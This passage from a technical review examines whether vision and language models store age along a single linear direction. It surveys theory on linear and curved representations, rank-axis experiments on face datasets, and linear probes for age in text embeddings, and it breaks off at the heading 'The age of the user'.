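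That is a worst case, and age may be easier to decode. But at realistic widths, accurate decoding isn't guaranteed without training. Kutluozen and colleagues probed DINOv3, a vision model with 768-entry embeddings, for the positions of figures in drawn scenes. The untrained version gave an R² of 0.33 or 0.66, depending on the probe's penalty on large weights, compared with about 0.9 after training. A similar gap for age would show that training had made age easier to decode.

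### Next-word prediction

A language model's last step gives a more specific reason to expect directions. The model has an embedding λ(x) for the text so far and a vector γ(y) for every word y in its vocabulary, and it makes the probability of each next word proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Dividing one probability by another and taking the logarithm gives

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{man}\mid x)}{P(\text{boy}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{man})-\gamma(\text{boy})\big)$$

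The final layer therefore has a direction for "man rather than boy" by construction. It also has one for "man rather than teapot", so this alone is little evidence of an age direction. An age direction exists only if "woman" minus "girl" and "cow" minus "calf" point the same way as "man" minus "boy".

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why concepts might be stored along a single direction. In its simplified model of language, a word is a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal, female and adult. A context determines some of these and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not its gender.

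The first reason to expect a single direction comes from contexts that leave age open. Suppose that in all of these contexts, the log-odds of the older word over the younger one have the same value K for every pair of words. Then λ·(man − boy) and λ·(woman − girl) both equal K, where λ is the context's vector, so λ·[(man − boy) − (woman − girl)] = 0. The two differences can therefore differ only in directions orthogonal to the vectors of all these contexts.

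This condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent, which they rarely are in real text. For example, a mention of homework makes "boy" more likely than "man" without stating anyone's age. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is strict, so they also look at training.

When a context does settle the age, the wrong word should have a probability of zero. The formula's probability can only approach zero, as λ·(man − boy) grows. Jiang and colleagues prove that if gradient descent (the standard training method) increases this product with the context embeddings held fixed, the differences for all the word pairs turn toward a single direction, the one that separates young contexts from old ones by the widest margin. If the context embeddings are trained too, the difference between old and young contexts also turns toward that direction.

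The proof covers a simplified part of next-word prediction, but the effect also appeared in simulations of the whole task with three to seven concepts, where differences for the same concept had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97. In the language model LLaMA-2, the difference between French and Spanish contexts matched the difference between French and Spanish words better than it matched unrelated concepts, though the match was much weaker than in the simulations.

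Park and colleagues start from the same formula and ask what angles between concepts mean. Since rescaling the vectors can change these angles without affecting the model's output, they choose a geometry in which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. They assume that a random vocabulary word's gender tells you nothing about its language, and likewise for other such pairs. This narrows the options to a family of geometries, and they use the simplest one, which they call a causal inner product:

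$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \gamma'$$

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. In this geometry, the three readings of the hypothesis coincide, so a concept's word direction is also its steering direction. In the original coordinates, the steering direction is the inverse of Cov(γ) multiplied by the word direction.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 by comparing each word pair for a concept with a direction computed from that concept's other pairs. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the pairs lined up with this direction clearly better than random word pairs did. Age was not one of the concepts tested, and the closest was probably small versus big.

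Different concepts were also nearly perpendicular, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critical blog post, points out that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and that multiplying by the inverse covariance pushes word vectors further apart. When a follow-up paper's experiments on categories such as mammals and animals were repeated for the post, the same pattern appeared for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions, for nonsense categories (one contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly"), and for untrained word vectors.

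Finding that age is perpendicular to gender in this geometry would therefore mean very little. But the criticism doesn't explain why "king" minus "queen" is parallel to "man" minus "woman", because random vectors aren't parallel to each other.

For age, the bigger limitation is that both theories cover only two-valued concepts and the last layer. Park and colleagues state that they don't address intermediate layers. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), a later paper on the same formula, Park, Nief and colleagues still treat two-valued concepts but see little reason to expect the space to be flat. They show that the point halfway between two context embeddings favors outputs that suit both contexts. Between "a black dog" and "a white dog", an image-matching model favored pictures of black-and-white dogs. Halfway between a context about a toddler and one about a pensioner, a language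 model would presumably favor words that suit both, which need not be words for middle age.

If each of more than two ages has its own word, the formula implies that the word vectors cannot lie on a straight line if the model is to be able to give a middle age such as 40 the highest probability. On a line, γ(a) = γ₀ + a·v, the score λ·γ(a) would rise or fall steadily with a, so the most likely age would always be the youngest or the oldest.

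A parabola is enough. If γ(a) = (a, a²) and λ = (m, −½)/s², the score is

$$\lambda\cdot\gamma(a) = \frac{m^2-(a-m)^2}{2s^2}$$

This gives a bell curve centered on age m with spread s. As m changes with s fixed, the context embeddings move along a straight line. Next-word prediction can therefore arrange contexts along a straight line by age, but only if the words for the ages lie on a curve.

### Recognizing new combinations

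A vision model has probably seen few photographs of ninety-year-olds on skateboards, but it should still recognize both the age and the skateboard. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what embeddings must look like for this to work. They imagine a grid of all combinations of k concepts and train a linear probe for each concept on only part of the grid. They require three things:

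- **Divisibility.** The probes have a region of embedding space for every combination.
- **Transferability.** Probes that learn from one part of the grid are right on all of it.
- **Stability.** Training on a different valid part gives exactly the same probabilities.

Their theorem covers concepts with two values and probes trained by gradient descent with a standard classification loss. The training part must contain either just over half of all combinations, or one starting combination plus the k others that differ from it in a single concept. If the three requirements hold, the embedding of a combination c is a sum with one vector per concept,

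$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i}$$

and the change vectors u₍ᵢ,₁₎ − u₍ᵢ,₀₎ of different concepts are perpendicular. With age and smiling as the two concepts, the embeddings of the four combinations form a rectangle.

The proof again uses the fact that gradient descent finds the boundary with the widest margin. Stability requires every training embedding to lie at the same distance from that boundary. Adding a smile to a face therefore can't move its embedding closer to the boundary between young and old, and changing the face's age moves the embedding straight across.

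Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that exact stability is an idealization. The theorem also assumes that the embeddings are given and only the probes are retrained, whereas in practice a vision model learns its embeddings once, from one dataset.

Real models fit the theorem partially. Uselis and colleagues tested models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on image collections containing every combination of a few properties. They considered only the directions that the probes use and scaled them to equal variance. Sums of one vector per concept then accounted for 40–60% of the variance, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Models that fit better also did better on unseen combinations.

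The average cosine similarity between directions for different concepts was 0.09–0.12 in the trained models and 0.32 in an untrained one. The untrained model had just as many dimensions, so high dimensionality alone doesn't explain why the directions were closer to perpendicular in the trained models.

This argument predicts that aging moves an embedding in the same direction whether or not the person is smiling, and that this direction is at right angles to the change from smiling. However, it doesn't restrict how the values within one concept are arranged, so the step from age 20 to 40 could point in a completely different direction from the step from 40 to 60. In the tests, ordered and continuous concepts took up to four principal components, and often no more than two, while a straight line would need only one.

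A limited number of dimensions gives some reason to expect a line. Uselis and colleagues prove that linear probes for k concepts need at least k dimensions, however many values each concept has. When an embedding represents many concepts in few dimensions, it therefore has room for little more than one direction per concept.

### Why similarity bends a concept into a curve

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) start from how similar neighboring values are. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For age, the values could be the numbers from 0 to 100, and the distance could be the gap in years. They scale the vectors that represent the values to length 1, so that only direction matters.

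The first assumption is that each value has a different vector and that small changes in the value make small changes in the vector. The vectors must then form the same kind of shape as the values. A range of ages gives an unbroken curve that never crosses itself, and the days of a year give a loop.

They also assume that, for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on the distance d and falls as d grows. They write it as g(d²), where g(0) = 1. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, which for a small gap is approximately −2g′(0)d². Adding up many small steps along the curve gives their theorem:

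$$L_{\text{curve}} = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\; L_{\text{concept}}$$

Equal steps in age therefore cover equal lengths of the curve. The curve has to bend because vectors of length 1 lie on a sphere, which contains no straight segments. If ages ten years apart have a cosine similarity of 0.9, each decade covers a distance of 0.45, and the curve from 20 to 100 is about 3.6 long. Two points on the sphere are never more than 2 apart, so this curve is at least 1.8 times as long as the straight line between its ends.

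They tested the theory on the activations of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, for the years 1900 to 1999. They isolated the part of each activation that concerns years with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation down into a few directions. They then linked each year to its ten nearest neighbors and measured its position as the distance from 1900 along these links.

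The positions matched the true order with a Kendall correlation of 0.97 and a Spearman correlation above 0.99. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so about 98.5% of the pairs were in the right order. This is strong evidence that the years are in order along a curve, but it doesn't show whether any straight line puts them in order.

Recent years were further apart than early ones, which didn't match the theory. When Modell and colleagues replaced the year with the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, distances along the curve matched with a correlation of 0.99. They chose this scale after the plain one had failed, so the match is weaker evidence for the theory. Ages also seem likely to be unevenly spaced, since one year changes a toddler much more than it changes a fifty-year-old.

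Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace such curves to the training text. How often two years appear near each other depends mainly on the gap between them. Classic word-embedding models learn only from such co-occurrences, so Karkada and colleagues could calculate the resulting shape. Suppose the association between two values falls off exponentially with the gap, as exp(−|Δx|/σ), where x runs from −1 to 1 across the whole range. Then, apart from constants, the principal components of the embedding are

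$$\big(a_1 \sin k_1x,\;\; a_2\cos k_2x,\;\; a_3\sin k_3x,\;\; \dots\big)$$

Each successive component oscillates faster and with a smaller amplitude. The predicted curves closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a large language model.

For example, suppose ages range from 20 to 60 and the association falls to 37% at a gap of 20 years (σ = 1). The first component then explains 45% of the variance and the participation ratio is about 3.9, so the representation is far from a line. Projections onto the first component have a correlation of 0.98 with age, but the trend reverses near both ends of the range. The projections start to fall beyond age 55, and the value at 60 is the same as at 51.

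A probe can mostly correct this by combining components, just as sin z and sin 2z combined into a nearly straight readout. Adding the third component raises R² from 0.95 to 0.99 and delays the turn to about 57. Karkada and colleagues prove for the looped case that the best probe's largest possible error shrinks as it uses more components. This can explain why linear probes read dates and places so well from curved embeddings.

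When Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from the statistics, the months still formed a circle, because seasonal words such as "ski" carry the same information. Words such as "kindergarten" and "pension" could similarly carry information about age. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry, including one among the chords in Bach's chorales.

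Karkada and colleagues mention that others have found curves for age in language models. Age probably fits their assumption less well than calendar years do, because 18 and 65 have a special status in law and in ordinary writing. Their calculation also applies only to text. For faces, the corresponding assumption would be that people of similar ages look alike, which is closer to what Modell and colleagues assume.

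### Lines within curves

A concept stored along a curve can still be read from a single direction. Modell and colleagues give the example of an arc where one coordinate is proportional to the value and another keeps the vector's length at 1, so projecting onto the first coordinate recovers the value exactly. They suggest that networks curve representations further because a curve through more dimensions lets the next layer compute more functions of the value in a single linear step. For age, one such function might be whether someone is close to 40, which a linear projection can't single out if ages lie on a straight line.

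A smooth curve also looks straight over a short stretch, but it may soon bend away from that line. On the half circle from the previous section, the direction of aging at 20 is perpendicular to the direction at 40. A vector that makes a 20-year-old slightly older would therefore not move a 40-year-old along the curve, even though the horizontal line keeps all five age groups in order.

*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) separates linear parts of an activation from curved ones using its tangent space, the set of directions in which neighboring activations lie. If a concept is stored along a fixed direction and varies in strength, the neighbors lie closer to or farther from the origin along that direction, so the activation vector lies in its own tangent space. If the activations form a circle around the origin, the vector points outward while its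 neighbors lie to either side, so its projection onto the tangent space is zero.

One test of this used a small network that added numbers modulo 53 while also reproducing a list of eight numbers. With only the tangent part of its activations, the network still reproduced the list almost perfectly, but its accuracy at addition fell to chance. With only the perpendicular part, it could still add but was much worse at reproducing the list.

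One study used a method called the J-lens to read words out of the activations of three language models. In Qwen, keeping the tangent part improved the readout on five of six test sets and made no difference on the sixth. In OLMo, the perpendicular part worked better for arithmetic, while in LLaMA, keeping either part made the arithmetic readout worse. This suggests that much of the readable content is linear, with arithmetic as a partial exception.

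The test would be awkward to apply to age because it detects whether activations can be scaled up and down, not whether they lie on a straight line. If ages lie on a straight line that misses the origin, their vectors don't point along that line, so the test counts part of each vector as curved. If ages lie on a curve but each can be represented more or less strongly, every vector lies in the tangent space at its own point, so the test counts them as linear. This second result agrees with Olah's preferred definition of "linear".

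*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a model can use a line within a curve. The researchers asked the language model Qwen2.5-7B which of two two-digit numbers was larger. Its activations for the numbers lie on a visible curve. But when the researchers replaced only an activation's component along one direction with the same component from a different number, the model often changed its answer accordingly.

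Hindupur and colleagues also worked out how the model compares two numbers. One attention head, a component that moves information between words, copies the first number to the position of the second. There the two numbers lie along nearly perpendicular directions, and a few neurons compare them within the resulting plane. Answering "Who is older?" also requires comparing two numbers, so a model could plausibly do it from a single direction even if its ages lie on a curve. Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to comparison and expect that tasks such as addition may depend on the curve itself.

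## Ordering faces by age along one line in vision models

One direction sorts faces by age quite well. The main evidence comes from Sonthalia and colleagues, who fit a linear regression to the embeddings of a frozen vision model and treat the regression's weights as a candidate rank axis. They then use Spearman's correlation to measure how well projections onto this axis sort photographs the regression hasn't seen.

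They tested seven encoders, which are models that turn an image into an embedding. These embeddings have 512 to 2,048 entries. Three of the encoders are image-only models (ResNet-50, ViT-B/32 and ConvNeXt V2), and a fourth, DINOv2, learned from images without labels. The other three are versions of CLIP, which learned to match photographs with their captions. The nine datasets cover seven attributes.

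Each score can be compared with three others. A regression on embeddings from an untrained copy of the encoder shows how much order it can find before the encoder has learned anything. A small neural network fitted to the same frozen embeddings shows how much a linear readout misses. Fine-tuning the whole encoder for the attribute shows how well that kind of encoder can learn it. The table gives averages over the seven encoders.

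| Attribute (dataset) | One direction | Untrained | Nonlinear readout | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (UTKFace) | 0.766 | 0.199 | 0.776 | 0.799 |
| Age (Adience) | 0.861 | 0.266 | 0.878 | 0.910 |
| Crowd size (UCF-QNRF) | 0.843 | 0.220 | 0.854 | 0.886 |
| Crowd size (ShanghaiTech-A) | 0.734 | 0.120 | 0.749 | 0.689 |
| Crowd size (ShanghaiTech-B) | 0.869 | 0.135 | 0.887 | 0.840 |
| Head pitch, up or down (Kinect) | 0.803 | 0.405 | 0.811 | 0.975 |
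| Head yaw, left or right (Kinect) | 0.434 | 0.078 | 0.597 | 0.967 |
| Head roll, sideways tilt (Kinect) | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.326 | 0.859 |
| Aesthetics (AVA) | 0.653 | 0.156 | 0.692 | 0.693 |
| Aesthetics (KonIQ-10k) | 0.761 | 0.435 | 0.793 | 0.901 |
| Decade of photograph (HCI) | 0.680 | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.722 |

If ages and projections both roughly follow a bell curve, the UTKFace score of 0.766 means that the older of two random people has the larger projection about 79% of the time, compared with 57% for the untrained encoders. A strict rank axis would require 100%, so the claim is about approximate order.

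Adience is probably the easier test. Its age groups run from 0–2 years to over 60, while the UTKFace photographs cover only ages 21 to 60. The gaps between Adience's groups (none covers ages 33 to 37, for example) also remove many borderline cases.

For age, a single direction achieves 97–98% of the nonlinear readout's improvement over the untrained encoders on both face datasets. For yaw, it achieves only 69%. Fine-tuned encoders order yaw almost perfectly, so the photographs contain the necessary information, but the original embeddings have either lost some of it or hold it in a form that one direction can't capture. In ConvNeXt V2, for example, the score for yaw rises from 0.384 with a single direction to 0.716 with the nonlinear readout. Because the comparison can reveal a large gap like this, the small gap for age is evidence about how the embeddings store age.

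Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that one direction orders an attribute better if the attribute varied more in the encoder's training data. This could also explain why CLIP does best on age and DINOv2 does best on yaw, since captions often mention children or old people but rarely which way a head is turned. The three CLIP models score 0.81–0.82 on UTKFace and 0.90–0.93 on Adience. DINOv2, which is trained without captions, still scores 0.770 and 0.853, so an encoder doesn't need language to put faces roughly in order of age.

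The linear readout sometimes scores higher than the nonlinear readout or fine-tuning, whose scores the study calls upper bounds. On UTKFace, for example, CLIP's ResNet-50 scores 0.820 with a linear readout and 0.790 after fine-tuning. The linear readout is also good by the standards of the field. With the largest CLIP model, its age estimates on UTKFace are off by 4.25 years on average, compared with 4.23 for MiVOLO, a specialized age estimator.

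### An axis from two photographs

Finding a rank axis doesn't take much data. About 1,000 of the more than 11,000 Adience training photographs were enough to achieve 95% of the regression's improvement over an untrained encoder. Sonthalia and colleagues also got an average correlation of about 0.75 on Adience from just two photographs, one from each end of the age range. They subtracted the young person's embedding from the old person's and scaled the result to length 1. A regression on two ordinary labeled photographs scored close to zero.

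The axis also includes the two people's differences in pose, lighting, sex and much else. The method still works because, in a space with many dimensions, the incidental ways a new photograph differs from others mostly don't line up with those differences.

Suppose ages are spread evenly along one direction, with k times the standard deviation of each of D unrelated directions. If n photographs are averaged at each end of the range, the correlation between age and projection is typically

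$$r \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{D}{6\,n\,k^4}}}$$

In an invented example with k = 2 and D = 75, age accounts for only 5% of the variance. One pair of photographs gives an axis about 60 degrees from the true age direction, yet the correlation is still 0.75. Using ten photographs at each end would raise the correlation to 0.96. An axis can therefore sort faces well by age even when it is far from the true age direction.

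The two-photograph result is also better evidence of order than the full regression. A regression with labels for every group can sort even the perpendicular arrangement, which has no order, but two photographs contain no information about where the middle groups belong. In a perpendicular arrangement, the two photographs would separate infants and people over 60 from everyone else but leave the other six groups mixed. Given the Adience group sizes reported in *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the correlation would be at most about 0.48. The measured correlation of 0.75 suggests that the embeddings themselves put the middle groups at least partly in order.

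Both results would also hold if ages lay on a half circle, so neither shows that they lie on a straight line. Projecting the half circle onto the line from youngest to oldest would still put every age group in the right order, and a linear probe would be so accurate that a nonlinear one could hardly improve on it.

Sonthalia and colleagues conclude that most of the ordinal information in the embeddings is linearly encoded. This conclusion is fair if it means that a linear readout can recover the order of the ages. To find out whether the ages form a line, one would have to count the dimensions that the age centroids span or test the axis on ages left out of the fit.

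### An axis from words

CLIP places photographs and sentences in the same space, so a text description can also define an axis. Sonthalia and colleagues tried both the embedding of a single prompt and the difference between the embeddings of two prompts that describe opposite extremes. They searched through 500 single prompts and 100 pairs, all written by a GPT model.

| Dataset | One prompt | Difference of two prompts | Regression on photographs |
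|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 0.577 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
| Adience | 0.670 | 0.782 | 0.917 |

On Adience, the best pair of descriptions does about as well as a pair of photographs. But someone without labeled faces wouldn't know which of the 100 pairs was best, and the pair they picked might do worse.

Earlier work had found that CLIP's text embeddings ordered ages poorly and had tried to correct this with training. Li, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *OrdinalCLIP*, checked whether prompts for closer ages had more similar embeddings. The order was right in only 49.7–54.8% of comparisons, which training raised to 65.9%. Training also reduced the error in estimating age on a third face dataset from 14.45 years to 2.32. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-to-Rank Meets Language*, later raised the share of correct comparisons to 71.9%.

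The rank-axis results suggest that much of the problem was with the text, since CLIP's embeddings of photographs were already well ordered. *Zero-Shot Rankability* (2026) reports less of this problem in newer multimodal language models, which take both images and text as input. In these models, axes derived from text reached 90% of the performance of axes fitted to labeled images, compared with 61% in models like CLIP. The paper attributes the difference to the newer models' ability to adapt an image's embedding to an instruction, and to a smaller gap between their image and text embeddings.

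A multimodal model's answers may not reflect all the age information in its activations. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* reports that linear probes on Qwen3-VL's activations reached a Spearman correlation of 0.938 on Adience at the best layer. With a simple prompt, the model named the right age group for 58% of faces, while a probe got 79% right. These probes have separate weights for each age group, so they don't test whether age is stored along a single axis.

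### Is there one age axis?

If an encoder has one direction for age, an axis fitted to one collection of faces should also sort another by age. Sonthalia and colleagues tested this with their two age datasets and, for comparison, with axes fitted to other attributes.

| Axis fitted to | Correlation with age in UTKFace | Correlation with age in Adience |
|---|---|---|
| Age, UTKFace | 0.81 | 0.55 |
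| Age, Adience | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Crowd size, UCF-QNRF | 0.16 | −0.39 |
| Crowd size, ShanghaiTech-B | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Aesthetics, KonIQ-10k | 0.06 | −0.08 |

The age axes transfer better than any of the others, but their correlations still drop a lot. In the crowd-size rows, an axis fitted to photographs of crowds sorts Adience faces by age in reverse, with a correlation of −0.39. Zero is therefore too low a baseline, because unrelated attributes can produce sizable correlations.

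The two age axes have a cosine similarity of only 0.36 (69 degrees apart), but this is far above the 0.02–0.04 expected from random directions in embeddings of this size. Sonthalia and colleagues take it as a sign of a "universal" age axis that both regressions capture imperfectly. However, the UTKFace age axis also has a cosine similarity of 0.22 with the KonIQ-10k aesthetics axis, about 60% of the similarity between the two age axes. They attribute this overlap between age and photo quality to unintended correlations in the data.

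However, the cosine between two axes is a poor predictor of how well one will order photographs by the other's attribute. Despite that cosine of 0.22, the UTKFace age axis hardly orders the KonIQ-10k photographs by quality (0.05). The crowd axis, which sorts Adience faces backwards by age, has a cosine of 0.02 with the Adience age axis. This is because cosine similarity weights every direction in the space equally, while the order of real photographs depends mostly on the directions in which they vary.

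One possible explanation for the mismatch between the axes is that the datasets' age labels cover different ranges. About 48% of the Adience photographs show people aged 20 or younger, while the UTKFace subset has none. Growing up also changes a face differently from growing old. *Dual-reference Age Synthesis* (2019) points out that children under ten differ from teenagers and adults in the shape of the face and the distance between the eyes. An axis fitted only to adults need not capture these differences, whereas one fitted to all ages is fitted to adults as well. This would explain why the Adience axis transfers better than the UTKFace axis. Sonthalia and colleagues instead suspect that differences in quality between the datasets are the cause.

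If growing up and growing old move an embedding in different directions, the path from infancy to old age is bent, which would explain the poor transfer from UTKFace to Adience. But the change of dataset could also explain it. Fitting and testing only on adults in both datasets would help separate the two explanations.

The regression may also rely on confounding traits. If the older people in one collection more often wear glasses or appear in sharper photographs, a regression will use that, and it will stop working in a collection without the same pattern. Networks that can use the whole image can also lose accuracy on new datasets. *Fair and accurate age prediction using distribution aware data curation and augmentation* (2020) trained whole networks to estimate age from UTKFace, and their average error rose from 5.23 years on UTKFace to 8.07 on three other datasets. (According to *A Call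 to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation* (2023), research on age estimation had largely neglected such tests.) A drop in accuracy on a new collection therefore doesn't show that age lacks a direction.

The axes could also differ even if age moves the embedding in the same direction in both datasets, because a regression axis is a readout and has to cancel unwanted variation. In the earlier brightness example, aging adds (1, 0) to a two-entry embedding and the best readout is (1, −1). Suppose the unwanted variation in a second dataset comes from makeup, which raises the first entry and lowers the second by the same amount. The best readout there is (1, 1). Each readout recovers age perfectly in the dataset where it was fitted, but the cosine between them is zero. If makeup varies as much as age, the first readout's correlation with age in the second dataset is 0.45.

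The cosine of 0.36 therefore can't settle whether there is one age direction. Comparing how each entry of the embedding covaries with age in the two datasets would be more informative, because this covariance estimates the signal direction instead of the readout. *Navigating Neural Space* found that such estimates come closer to a concept's true direction, although it used yes-or-no labels and left other kinds of concept to future research. Traits that accompany age would still affect the estimate.

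Together, the transfer results suggest that the age direction is partly shared, but they don't show whether the remaining mismatch comes from the encoder or the data.

### Faces, hands and the number three

A later, broader study by the same team, *Do vision models know that three is three?*, covers 46 encoders. It tests whether a change of concept points in the same direction in settings that look nothing alike. It uses handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres for the change from two to three, and faces from UTKFace and photographs of hands for the change from young to old.

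Within each setting, the researchers pair images of one value with similar images of the other, such as a "2" and a "3" in similar handwriting. They subtract the embeddings in each pair and average the differences to get a direction. Then they measure the average cosine between this direction and the differences in another setting, and compare it with the result for random pairs. Because the direction is an average difference, it is closer to the signal than a regression axis is.

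The change from two to three had a consistent direction within every setting in every encoder. Two groups will generally pass this test if their average embeddings differ, so the result is weaker than it sounds. The direction found in one setting carried over to another in only 46.9% of tests. The paper calls this fragmented linearity, meaning that an encoder has a separate direction for the same change in each setting.

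The young-to-old direction carried over between faces and hands in 87 of 92 tests (94.6%). This is good evidence that most vision encoders share at least part of an age direction between very different kinds of image. But a small overlap is enough to pass, so the result doesn't show that the directions are the same. In one CLIP model, the change from two to three passed every test across settings with cosines of 0.08–0.29, compared with 0.51–0.74 within settings. In an encoder trained on labeled images, some comparisons passed with a cosine of just 0.03.

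The test also compares only two age groups, so it can't show whether the ages in between are in order. The paper's explanation for the strong result is that wrinkles indicate age on both faces and hands, while a handwritten 3 and three raised fingers share no such cue. If so, the shared direction may represent wrinkles more than age. Wrinkles don't distinguish a toddler from a teenager, so this direction would be little help in sorting the younger half of Adience.

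## Reading a person's age from language models

The face datasets record age in years or in eight groups. Most studies of text use only two labels, such as "young" and "elderly", so they provide much less evidence on whether ages lie in order along a direction.

A linear probe trained on two labels can succeed whether the full range of ages forms a line, a half circle or the perpendicular arrangement. A classifier over several age groups doesn't need the ages to be in order either, since each group gets its own direction. Only a regression on years has to place every age along a single direction, and its success is weak evidence that the ages are ordered unless researchers test it on ages they left out of the fit.

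Researchers can also fit a direction to two extremes and then test it on people in between, as in the experiment with two photographs. This is a good test of whether the direction orders people by age, but studies of text have rarely used it.

### Old words and young words

In *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*, Uriot (2024) looked for an age direction in 19 text embedding models, using 22 pairs of opposites such as "retiree" and "student" or "centenarian" and "infant". Uriot subtracted the embeddings in each pair, computed the principal components of these differences, and used the AUROC to measure how well each component separated the old words from the young ones.

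Uriot found that the first component, which earlier work had used, isn't always the best choice. In one model, the fourth component separated male from female words best. For age, the first component was best in the model that separated old and young words most clearly, while in the weakest model no component separated them well. These are components of the differences between paired words, so they don't show whether age is one of the main ways embeddings vary.

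Uriot considers a concept poorly captured if the best AUROC is below 0.8. This threshold is too low, because Uriot used the same words to compute the components and to choose the best one. If the 44 embeddings were random vectors with a thousand entries, the best of the 22 components would typically score about 0.78. A fair test would score the chosen component on new words.

Uriot also reports that two components often do much better than one. A linear classifier with two components multiplies each by a weight and adds the results, which amounts to projecting onto a single direction. The improvement therefore means only that the best direction is a combination of the two components, not that a concept such as age needs two dimensions.

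Another of Uriot's tests comes closer to measuring order. Ten volunteers rated character traits on a scale from old to young, and Uriot compared the ratings with the projections of sentences about people with those traits. The correlation was 0.51–0.77 in ten of the models and 0.02–0.36 in the other nine. However, the traits are mostly stereotypes of either old people ("forgetful") or young people ("tech-savvy"). A direction that separated the two sets without ordering the traits within either set could produce correlations this high. The results therefore support linear decodability for two groups in some models, but none of the later claims on the list.

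### Why probes succeed and fail

Some of Uriot's weaker results came from general-purpose language models such as Llama 3.1, where the embedding came from a single token at the end of the text. Results were much stronger with averaging over a whole sentence. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) put phrases such as "young employee" and "elderly employee" into 340 sentence contexts and averaged each model's middle-layer activations over the sentence. Linear probes separated young from elderly with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six models, which ranged from BERT-base to Qwen2.5-7B.

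This perfect score is weak evidence about age. The average includes the activation for the word "elderly" itself, and the tests used new contexts but the same eight pairs of age words. A probe could have learned the sixteen words separately, even if the model represented them as having nothing in common.

The AUROC can also stay almost the same when the separation between groups shrinks substantially. When another language model rewrote the sentences to sound more natural, the distance between young and elderly sentences in Qwen fell from 18.5 standard deviations to 4.5, but the AUROC only fell from 1.000 to 0.999.

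In ordinary text, most sentences don't mention anyone's age. To imitate this, Hai and Li built sets of 300 sentences in which only 30% contained an age word and the rest had random labels. The AUROC dropped to 0.706–0.728. They also derived the highest score that any probe could reach. Let α be the share of sentences with an age word, s the distance between the groups in standard deviations, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Then

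$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\max} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

The AUROC compares one sentence labeled old with one labeled young, and the three terms cover the cases where both, one or neither contain an age word. With α = 0.3 and well-separated groups, at least one sentence has an age word in 51% of comparisons, and the probe gets these right. In the other 49% it is right half the time, so the total is 0.51 + 0.245 = 0.755. The formula assumes that the neutral sentences lie halfway between the two groups. Under that assumption, a nonlinear probe can't score higher either.

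A probe that scores 0.71 on realistic text might therefore be reading a model that separates old from young perfectly. Hai and Li give three reasons why a linear probe can fail:

- Too few texts carry the signal. With 300 texts, at least 5–6% have to mention age before a probe can be told apart from chance, however well the model separates the groups.
- The sample is too small to fit the probe well.
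- The representation is curved. A linear probe depends on the straight-line distance between two groups. At opposite ends of the half circle, young and old are 3.14 units apart along the curve but only 2 units apart in a straight line.

Nonlinear probes rarely helped in these experiments, although they can fit curved representations. Across the six models and four traits (age, gender, race and religion), a small neural network typically scored 0.015 below the linear probe. It beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only 4 of 72 comparisons. The other nonlinear method, a kernel classifier, never beat it by that much.

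Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026), in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, made a similar comparison for a wide range of identity groups, using eight datasets and eleven families of models. The linear classifier did slightly better overall, by 0.08 standard deviations. But a small neural network did clearly better on Jigsaw, which has 10 to 20 times as many training examples as the other two hate-speech datasets, and the network kept its advantage when tested on other datasets. Flexible probes need more data, so Hai and Li's samples of 300 may have been too small for a nonlinear probe to show an advantage.

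Schröder and colleagues report their comparison by dataset and model, with no separate result for age. Scores varied a lot between identity groups, and they found no pattern that held across datasets. They also used only the last layer. In the two models where Hai and Li scanned every layer, the last layer never performed best when few sentences mentioned the trait.

Schröder and colleagues note that researchers agree one linear feature is enough for binary gender, while it's unclear whether this holds for other traits. Their experiment can't settle that, because their linear classifier can use a different direction for every group.

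*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) describes a more direct check, which compares a classifier trained on the full embeddings of first names with one trained only on their projections onto a gender direction. If the projection, a single number, predicts gender about as well as the full embedding, the direction has captured the concept. Applied to several age groups, this check would show how much information about age lies outside the candidate direction.

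### The age of the user

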